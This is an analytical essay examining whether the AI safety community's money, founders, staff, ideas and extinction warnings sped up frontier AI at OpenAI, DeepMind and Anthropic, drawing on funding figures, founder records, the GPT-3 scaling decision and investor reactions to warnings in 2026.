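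The trial evidence makes his suggestion that the first donors would have given more look doubtful. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman testified that OpenAI was then running "on a shoestring". OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Open Philanthropy gave $10 million that year, a fifth of the gifts and about a third of OpenAI's $30.6 million cloud-computing bill. At the 2018 rate of fundraising, OpenAI would have needed about two and a half months to replace that money.

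It is more plausible that OpenAI would have looked for investors earlier. Musk's departure is the closest thing to a test of this, because OpenAI lost its largest donor. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs, OpenAI set up a for-profit company, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 26 times what Musk had given. But few ordinary investors were eager to invest before then. Khosla Ventures, a Silicon Valley firm, made an early investment in OpenAI that was twice as large as any initial investment it had made before, and its founder sent his backers an apology for how "foolhardy" it looked, according to Fortune (2026).

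A participant in the same forum discussion argued that money mattered more than Moskovitz thought, because research is unpredictable and a lab with more money can run more experiments, any of which might impress the next investor. Moskovitz replied that as a board member of Vicarious, another AI research company, he had seen many funding rounds succeed on a good story and modest progress. Both could be right about different companies. OpenAI needed much more money than most, and it had to convince Microsoft that a research lab could become a business.

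The case that other investors would have replaced safety-minded funders is stronger for Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn said that without him and Moskovitz, the founders would have raised an equivalent sum elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. As an investor, Tallinn has an obvious interest in believing this, but the founders had just built GPT-3, and someone else would probably have backed them.

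Anthropic might still have developed differently if it had raised the same sum from other people. Tallinn had the impression that the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a large part in their early strategy. At the time of the first round, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term. Less patient investors might have pushed for a product sooner. If so, Tallinn's money slowed AI products down, at least at first, though it also helped start a company that later competed to build the most capable models.

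Tallinn's argument applies less well to FTX. FTX's investment was four times the size of Anthropic's entire first round, and it came in 2022, when technology shares were falling and ChatGPT had not yet shown that the public wanted such products. Amazon and Google invested heavily only after it had. Anthropic might have found $500 million from someone else in the spring of 2022, but it might also have had to accept less and train smaller models for a year. FTX's investment may have been the hardest to replace of all the safety-linked investments in Anthropic, though it is also the one that least deserves to be called safety-linked.

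### Approval and control

Money from people who worry about AI can also lead others to think a company is safe to support. This was one of Wei Dai's reasons for not investing in Anthropic. Tallinn was unsure whether his backing helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, but if it did, a venture capitalist offering the same sum could not have fully replaced him.

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) made a similar objection to Open Philanthropy's grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, which mainly gained an endorsement as an AI safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the endorsement conspicuous. Later financial records show that OpenAI was short of money, which weakens his claim about the sum but not his claim about the endorsement,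 since a lab can need both cash and approval. Open Philanthropy hoped that working with a leading lab would make concern about AI risk more respectable, and the same association could easily make the lab more respectable to people worried about risk.

Funders also received very different amounts of control for their money. Open Philanthropy got a board seat and a formal role in safety for $30 million, while FTX paid about $500 million, almost 17 times as much, for non-voting shares.

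## How much of the talent and which ideas came from the safety community?

Safety-minded funders paid for only a small part of frontier AI, but people worried about its dangers helped found and run the companies that built it. They may also have supplied some of the ideas those companies followed.

### Founders who had already raised the danger

The table counts founders who, before the company began, had published research on making AI safe, managed such work, or publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic. Later statements don't count, because the head of a successful AI company has good reasons to say that safety was always the goal.

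| Company | Founders | Founders with an earlier record | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | 3 | 1 | Shane Legg |
| OpenAI (2015) | 11 | 2 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk |
| Anthropic (2021) | 8 | 4 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Chris Olah |

Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis. Musk said in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman warned on his blog in 2015 that "things could get out of control very quickly" and proposed compulsory safeguards. Dario Amodei and Olah co-wrote the 2016 paper on AI safety problems, and Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Daniela Amodei had led safety and policy at OpenAI.

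That makes seven founders out of 22, or 32%. But a record of concern doesn't prove that concern was the motive. Altman and Musk also wanted to beat Google, and without them the figure is 23%. If we instead add Anthropic's other four founders to the seven, because they left OpenAI for a company that promised to put safety first, it is 50%. The count also depends on the timing rule, which leaves out John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper about six months after helping to found OpenAI.

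The rule is harder to apply to early senior staff because no complete list of them exists, and counting only well-known names would mostly measure whose projects succeeded. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei would qualify, since he arrived in 2016, shortly after the safety paper came out. So would Paul Christiano, who had written about alignment for years before he joined in 2017. Alec Radford, who built GPT-1, would not qualify, because he made no public commitment to safety work.

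### Safety staff and everyone else

The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on catastrophic risk from AI in 2022, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, put the number at about 1,100 in 2025. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in 2024, said that about 30 of its staff had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August of that year. Thirty people would be about 4% of the 2023 workforce.

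Supporters of recruitment programmes sometimes argue that the programmes lower the ratio of people working on AI capabilities to people working on safety. One forum commenter gave a hypothetical example with 10,000 people working on capabilities, 1,000 on safety, and a programme that sends 500 recruits to each side. The ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, because the safety side would grow by 50% and the capabilities side by only 5%.

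The argument assumes that each recruit has roughly an average effect. If one of the 500 capabilities recruits starts a new lab, or persuades an existing one to attempt a much larger model, 5% could be far too low. Another commenter made a different case for letting worried people take capabilities jobs, arguing that if they refuse, the main effect is that people who care less do the work, and any slowdown is secondary. That is plausible when replacements are plentiful, as they are now, but less so for OpenAI's small research staff in 2018.

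### Career advice and jobs at the labs

In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25% listed a university group among their top four influences, 20% listed 80,000 Hours, and 11% listed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. The respondents included employees of AI labs, but the published figures don't separate them from the rest, so we can't tell how many people these influences led to labs. Coefficient Giving also found some respondents through groups that it funded, which probably inflated those groups' percentages.

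Neel Nanda expected to go into finance when he had a career advice call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at university. They persuaded him to gather information about AI safety instead of waiting until he was certain, and introduced him to people at the labs. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but did three AI safety internships, one at DeepMind, and then joined Anthropic. He now studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind. The safety community seems to have drawn him away from finance and into AI, though to do safety research rather than product development.

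Critics have accused 80,000 Hours of also filling jobs that have little to do with safety. One complained that its job board advertised jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support at AI labs. The charity removed one software job, saying it now looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement, and kept most of the others. In the discussion of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a participant asked whether a charity's recommendations also improve the labs' reputations. That effect could reach far more people than the vacancies do, but it is harder to measure.

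Many safety researchers have ended up at Anthropic. Richard Ngo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, reports Habryka's claim that most of the talent in effective altruism is now there, but says he has not tried to check it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, accepted that the company may be absorbing too much of the field's talent. He worried about groupthink and about people becoming less willing to criticise their employer, but joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was the best place for his work on how its AI should behave.

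### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026, concern about AI had spread well beyond safety teams. Employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy of the list made on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
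| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The table shows shares of the signatories, not of each company's staff. Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic, so the gap in concern per employee could be much wider than it appears in the table, unless we compare only their AI researchers. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, engineers who train new models, and people in sales and recruitment.

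We can't infer from the list that the safety community caused this concern. Some signatories, such as Olah, had worked on safety for a decade. Others may have become worried because of what their own models did, or signed because their colleagues and managers did. Anthropic also attracts people who were worried before they applied. Ngo credits the safety community with convincing several of the most influential AI researchers of the risk, which would explain some of the signatures. To find out how many, someone would have to ask the signatories when and why they first became concerned.

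People can worry about AI's risks and still build more powerful AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the risks, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted themselves more than their rivals. If he is right, having more safety-minded staff does not necessarily make a company slower to build more powerful AI.

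### General AI as an engineering goal

The idea of building a machine with general intelligence is much older than the safety community. Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, and the organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College hoped to make significant progress in one summer. After repeated disappointments, most researchers turned to narrower problems. By the 2000s, those who still treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a practical goal included the Singularity Institute, which at first wanted to build it, and the researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped start a conference on AGI in 2008.

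DeepMind's founders were therefore acting on an old idea that few others would fund, though Vicarious, a company with similar ambitions, also started in 2010. The safety community contributed by taking the idea seriously when most scientists did not, and by introducing the founders to an investor who did.

In a forum discussion, one participant defended current safety work by arguing that Yudkowsky accounted for a large share of all serious talk about AGI in 2008 and could have sped up its development, but that the idea is now "in the water supply" at every major lab. An opponent replied that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and that people who think hard about where AI is going still cause a lot of acceleration by working out what comes next. The opponent cited Anthropic, whose staff took the possibility of AI improving itself more seriously than their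 rivals did, which supposedly helped them catch up from far behind. This might be true, but Anthropic had other advantages that could also explain its progress, such as founders who had just built GPT-3.

### Scaling language models at OpenAI, 2018–2020

The decision to make language models much larger is the best candidate for a decisive idea from the safety community. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, it grew partly out of safety research. In 2017, one of Dario Amodei's teams used human preferences to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei then wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people, who could give it feedback. GPT-1 was too weak for that. Radford collected a larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, up to GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

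GPT-2 convinced Amodei that scaling language models might be the fastest path to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible without releasing the results immediately. A long lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before less careful developers caught up.

Microsoft was about to provide a computer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train one model, which became GPT-3. Until then, a few dozen chips had counted as a lot. Many colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and some preferred to increase the size gradually. Among the other leaders who backed him, Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the boldest attempt possible.

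Scaling also helped OpenAI raise money for more scaling. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI, because he wanted a model that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

Amodei's circle was the first to act on the idea at a very large scale, though Baidu had published similar findings in 2017 and Sutskever already believed in it. Without them, OpenAI would still have had Radford's model, Google's transformer design and Sutskever's enthusiasm, but it might have taken several smaller steps instead of one large one, and had less to show Gates in 2019. They therefore had a substantial effect on when GPT-3 was built, but a much smaller one on whether anybody would ever have built such a model.

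### "Moderate accelerationists"

An essay posted online in 2025 uses this history to argue that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start. They scaled up GPT, published findings that helped competitors follow, and then founded another company that competed on capabilities. The plan to delay release also failed, because OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. According to the essay, the founders should have looked for allies and tried to stop the scaling, even if OpenAI had forced them out for it.

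The essay rejects the defence that another company would soon have done the same, and claims that Google held back until ChatGPT appeared. After GPT-3, Google's leaders did turn down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. But several companies, including Google, announced models as large as GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out, so the essay exaggerates how long other companies waited, even if none of them would have gone first.

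The author admits that the essay is not a balanced analysis and that it gives safety people too much of the credit for GPT. Sutskever officially directed the scaling of these models, and Radford co-led the work with Amodei.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 commented that many of the factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic. The employee also disagreed with the author about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee did not list the alleged errors, citing a lack of time and saying that some of the relevant information was not public. The complaint is about Hao's reliability on Anthropic, so it does little to undermine her account of OpenAI before 2021, though that account still depends heavily on one book.

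### Measurements that might guide developers

Safety researchers also measure what AI can do so that governments and companies can anticipate dangers, but developers might use the same measurements as goals. The best-known of these measurements is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in 2025. An AI system with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour.

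Others had similar ideas before METR. In 2023, Ngo suggested describing AI systems by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can do. Academics had built SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. About six months after its release, Jurkovic called for a study of how well humans do on it, and estimated that 200 problems at one hour each would cost about $20,000. He argued that a human benchmark would help people predict when AI could do the work of software engineers.

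The time horizon drew attention to longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* welcomes this, but complains that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025" and that the safety community revised its forecasts and research priorities too readily because of them. If so few tasks have that much influence, a developer could improve its standing by training on similar ones. One of the measure's main authors has also warned against reading too much into it, explaining in a post published by METR (2026) that the horizon is imprecise and does not show how long an AI can work by itself.

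It is less clear that the measure changed what companies tried to build. Jurkovic's discussion quotes internal documents, described in the press in 2024, which show that OpenAI was already training a system to carry out long tasks months before METR published its graph. Companies had an obvious reason to build such systems, because customers will pay more for finished work than for short answers. A participant in the forum dispute about AGI still thought that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, underestimated how much METR was contributing to acceleration. Evidence that a company changed its research plans or training data because of METR's results would support that claim better.

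### Counting people, citations and ideas

The GPT-3 paper shows how much the community's share depends on what we count. Six of its 31 authors (19%) later co-founded Anthropic, but those six include the first two authors and the last, positions that usually go to the people who did the most work and the person who led it. Amodei might deserve most of the credit for pushing for a model of that size, while Baidu's researchers deserve credit for first publishing evidence that larger models would improve predictably.

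Counting citations leads to yet another answer. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling is much better known than Baidu's, so a citation count favours the people who made the idea famous. Four of the OpenAI paper's ten authors later founded Anthropic, but each citation counts equally for all ten. Citation counts also miss the influence of ideas that spread in private. For example, Geoffrey Irving took a memo in favour of scaling language models from OpenAI to DeepMind and circulated it among his new colleagues.

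### Does helping to create a lab count?

The largest disagreement in the forum dispute was about what counts as capabilities work. The defender of safety research argued that safety researchers make up a small part of the people advancing AI but a large part of the people making it safer, so their research probably matters more for safety than for capabilities. Christiano, whom Conjecture quoted, similarly predicted that the capabilities gained incidentally from safety research should be a small part of total progress. Conjecture replied that before ChatGPT so few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and under so little commercial pressure, that useful methods could easily have gone undiscovered.

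The opponent in the forum thought this comparison left out the most important contribution, "helping create AGI labs". If that counts as capabilities work, the opponent argued, the safety community did "a very significant fraction" of all such work over the last decade. The defender accepted that the community had helped create the labs and caused some acceleration, and recalled that Barnes had predicted this in 2021. But the defender did not expect it to continue on that scale.

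The two positions are partly compatible, because safety research can add little to capabilities even if founding a lab adds a great deal. But "a very significant fraction" is justified only if founders get credit for much of what their companies later did. Thousands of engineers did that work, Microsoft and others paid for it, and many of those engineers might have built similar systems at Google.

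## Did warnings of extinction draw money and people into AI?

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everybody is also claiming that AI could become extremely powerful. Some listeners will take that as a reason to keep away from it, and others as a reason to build it, buy it or invest in it. Writers who say the warnings backfired often merge three separate claims:

- The marketing claim is that AI companies exaggerate the danger on purpose, to make their products look powerful.
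- The inspiration claim is that sincere warnings led founders and researchers to build AI.
- The investor claim is that sincere warnings persuaded investors to pay for it.

These claims put the responsibility on different people. If the marketing claim is true, the companies accelerated AI and the safety community at most lent them credibility. The other two claims are about the community's own effect. All three could be true, but a writer can't consistently call the same warning both sincere and a sales trick. Torres, for example, wrote in Salon that the people who warned about AI started the race "inadvertently". This is the inspiration claim, and it assumes that they meant what they said.

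Each claim also predicts something different:

| Claim | Timing | What investors hear | Who warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Warnings grow louder when a company needs money or customers | The danger is part of the pitch, as a sign of power | Mostly people with AI to sell |
| Inspiration | Founders voice the worry before they start the company | Nothing in particular | At first, people with nothing to sell |
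| Investor | Funding rises after a major warning by more than other AI news explains | Investors cite the danger as a reason to invest | Anyone investors listen to |

### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

The best-known evidence for the inspiration claim is Sam Altman's Twitter post of 3 February 2023. As reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), the post said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He joked that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

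Altman is a good source on why he helped start OpenAI, but he had no part in DeepMind's early funding and is a poor source on it. He also had a motive for teasing Yudkowsky, who had been blaming companies like his for endangering the world, and Torres thinks the post was partly trolling. If Yudkowsky started the race, Altman is less to blame for it. The post could still be true, but these are reasons not to treat "more than anyone else" as a considered estimate.

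Yudkowsky's own account is quite different. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they spoke to Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed and told them that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also spoke to Dario Amodei before he joined OpenAI and advised him against scaling up AI. They too have an interest in their account, since it clears them of blame.

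The two accounts are compatible. Altman could have learned from Yudkowsky that superhuman AI was possible and dangerous, and then ignored his advice about what to do. That advice matters a great deal for how much blame Yudkowsky deserves, but it doesn't change how much difference his warnings made. If OpenAI would not have started without those warnings, then the warnings accelerated AI, even though he argued against founding the company.

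### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Musk recommended it that August in a tweet comparing AI with nuclear weapons. In October he said AI was probably our "biggest existential threat", and early in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists both the October statement and the donation in a chronology. Altman praised Bostrom's book in February 2015, in a blog post where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He and Musk announced OpenAI ten months later.

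This sequence is suggestive, but Musk was worried before he could have read the book. He had already invested in DeepMind to keep watch on it. Google, the rival that OpenAI's founders feared, bought DeepMind six months before the book was published. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist", which probably added to Musk's worry. The book probably made an existing fear more respectable and urgent. It is much less clear that OpenAI needed the book to get started, because its founders' fear of Google might have been enough.

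The timing fits the claim that warnings inspired people to start AI companies, since Legg, Musk and Altman all voiced their worry before starting theirs. But an early interest in superhuman machines could explain both the worry and the companies. Legg contributed to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001. Torres notes that its stated subjects included strategies for accelerating the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI redesigns itself and becomes far more intelligent than people. People in that circle were both excited and alarmed from the beginning, so it is hard to say which feeling drew them in.

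In June 2015, while he was helping to set up OpenAI, Altman predicted that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". A listener who believed him could reasonably have decided to join one of those companies.

### Criti-hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 to describe the work of critics who accept a company's claims about what its technology can do, but call the results terrible instead of wonderful. Their attacks also advertise the product. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists, who may be sincere.

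The word has since taken on a more accusing sense. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), published by the British campaign group Pull The Plug, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism by technology companies that want to promote their own power. This is the marketing claim, and unlike Vinsel's original idea, it requires evidence of intent.

Other critics had made the accusation earlier. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued in 2023 that fear of a future superintelligence distracts from the harm a few large companies already do with AI. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects several versions of the argument. According to these critics, talk of extinction makes a company's technology look sophisticated, gives its executives more influence over regulation, draws attention away from copyright and surveillance, and encourages investment. They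 add that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote the companies' interests.

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that AI insiders who warn of extinction are describing their own work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) likewise argues that such warnings generate press and impress investors.

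The critics are right that a warning can flatter the person who gives it, but a promise can do the same. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a 2024 column, pointed out that people who expect AI to destroy us and people who expect it to save us agree that it is immensely powerful, a view that puts their own work "at the center of the universe". A company that wants to look powerful can promise to cure cancer without inviting politicians to shut it down. Critics who call the warnings marketing have to explain why a company would choose to frighten people instead.

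### Who warns, and who doesn't

Most leaders of the companies with the most money at stake in AI played down its dangers. If warnings of extinction were good for business, these companies should have given the most warnings. In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that fear of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

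Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm with AI. He evidently expected talk of catastrophe to hurt his company more than it helped.

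The four big spenders on data centres are Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, and most of them played the danger down. Alphabet is a mixed case. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Alphabet's DeepMind, put the odds of extinction at "not zero" and thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss them (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

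Defenders of the marketing claim can limit it to start-ups with little revenue, which need investors to believe that they are about to change the world. Microsoft, by contrast, already has products that people buy. If they are right, we would expect a founder to warn loudly while raising early money and more quietly once the company is established.

Altman's record fits this quite well. In 2015 he called AI the greatest threat to humanity. In 2023 he left extinction out of the concerns he listed to Congress, and later that year he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. But his record fits a sincere founder just as well. Someone frightened in 2015 could have become more hopeful by 2023, or have come under pressure from investors and lawyers to sound more hopeful. Altman also published the 2015 warning on his blog ten months before OpenAI's launch, when he had no AI product to advertise,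 and the company began as a nonprofit.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call warnings of human extinction a corporate publicity stunt (openparliament.ca). He said researchers had raised these concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He thought the chief executives were frightened of what they were about to build and wanted somebody to stop the race, but did not believe anyone could. He also mentioned other motives, including money and, for some people in the industry, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

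The concern is older than the companies, so they didn't invent it, but they could still exploit it. Krueger himself allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Yudkowsky and Soares also think some cynicism about these executives is justified, but they say the labs routinely play the danger down. They are right that whether a warning is profitable has no bearing on whether it is true, though a true warning could still have brought in money.

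### Did investors pay because of the danger?

Investment in AI rose at about the same time as the warnings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite figures showing that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. Risto Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

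The dates support their explanation, at least for the largest investment. Microsoft's January 2023 deal with OpenAI came two months before the pause letter and four months before the statement on extinction.

An episode from 2019 supports the critics' argument better. That February, OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, saying people might use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt, and five months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. The warning may have helped attract attention, but by Hao's account it was a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 that won over Bill Gates. The warning was also about misinformation, a far less dramatic danger than extinction.

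Companies' private statements to investors are better evidence than their statements to newspapers. When Anthropic was raising money in early 2023, TechCrunch obtained a document in which the company predicted that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI told potential investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that its newest model had sped up growth, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Both pitches emphasise what the models can do and what customers will pay.

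No published study appears to test directly whether warnings of extinction move money, though two lines of research come close. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. A computer program grouped the articles into topics and matched the topics to seven kinds of harm. Shen tested whether companies whose share prices move with news about one kind of harm earn different returns from other companies. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect, worth roughly half a percentage point a month, and Shen suspects that the real cause was news about AI regulation. Warnings of extinction would mostly fall under the safety and failures of AI systems, but the program matched no topics to that category, so the study could not test whether those warnings matter.

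Economists have also examined interest rates on US government bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so growing hope and growing fear of extinction should both push interest rates up, but rates fell. Bond buyers apparently did not see the new models as signs of either future, or else they became more uncertain and saved more. However, the economists looked at product launches, not warnings of extinction.

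A direct test would look at share prices on the days of major warnings. For each company that depends heavily on AI, a researcher would calculate

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the rest of the market that day

If the investor claim is right, these figures should be positive on average. But warnings often arrive alongside other news, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The statement on extinction appeared on 30 May 2023, the same day that Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion. Nvidia's shares had already jumped the previous week because of a sales forecast, so it would be a mistake to credit the warning. A fair test would compare the days of many warnings with days on which a prominent person made an equally bold but optimistic prediction.

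Start-ups have no daily share price, so measuring how warnings affect investment in them requires an experiment. A researcher could write descriptions of imaginary AI companies, add a founder's warning that the technology could end humanity to a random half, and ask venture capitalists how much they would invest in each. The researcher could also test the inspiration claim by showing engineers job advertisements that differ in the same way.

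### How investors received the warnings of 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 provided a rough natural test of whether extinction warnings draw money and people into AI. In September, Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic was weeks from its initial public offering, and many people decided that Hubinger had either blundered or was using fear to market the company. Serazio (2026) took the second view in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

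Analysts in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) were mostly indifferent to warnings of extinction. Naveen Sarma of S&P said the end of civilisation didn't come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on revenue, though he thought the attention was useful before a share sale. The article also suggests that danger could attract money, because companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves if it is a serious threat. This is the clearest explanation anyone has offered of how the warnings could draw in investors, but the article doesn't identify an investor who bought shares for this reason.

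Others saw the warnings as bad for shareholders. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the value of the security company CrowdStrike.

In October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company acknowledged in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risks filled 93 pages, or 28% of the prospectus. The rocket and AI company SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250 pages to describe its risks, or about 15%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback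 from runaway AI*.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence that talk of extinction is marketing, because American law requires companies to list their risks and shareholders can sue over a serious omission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz found that existential risk came up only briefly. He thought Anthropic was playing the danger down to sound like a normal company. He also noted the company's argument that it would lose to rivals if it failed to build AI that improves itself, which is a case for speed. The critics' best evidence is the letter to shareholders, in which the founders write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

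The warnings had no obvious effect on Anthropic's price. In the week of Coxon's post, Axios reported that the company might be worth $2 trillion, and prospective buyers still gave figures up to that level in early October, according to The Paypers. They lowered their estimates to about $1.4 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. On 19 November, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributed some of the demand to fear of missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

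These estimates are too rough to rule out a small effect in either direction. But they are hard to reconcile with a large one, because investors had just seen some of the most widely read warnings about AI, and their estimates moved for other reasons.

### Officials and the public

The publicity caused the companies political trouble. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argued that the warnings could lead to pauses in data centre construction and spoil the companies' share sales, making them "a massive failure" as marketing. Anthropic's successful listing suggests this was too strong. Candidates sceptical of data centres did well in the November elections, but Americans had turned against AI over jobs and electricity bills well before they heard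 about extinction. The article also pointed out that people who speak out can benefit through book deals, podcasts and jobs with campaign groups.

Many members of the public didn't believe the warnings. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics who immediately dismissed them as another attempt by the industry to scare people. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of AI companies, rejected the idea that AI might end the human species within five years, but he didn't conclude that the warning was a sales trick. He valued Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and defended Coxon against personal attacks that seemed to come from the right.

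Warnings of extinction can persuade people who come to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power was 70%. People who attend such a talk are not typical of the public. It would be more useful to know whether the warnings drew any of them into AI, since a student convinced that AI will decide humanity's future might avoid the AI companies or apply to one.

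## By how many weeks, months or years is the safety community said to have advanced AI?

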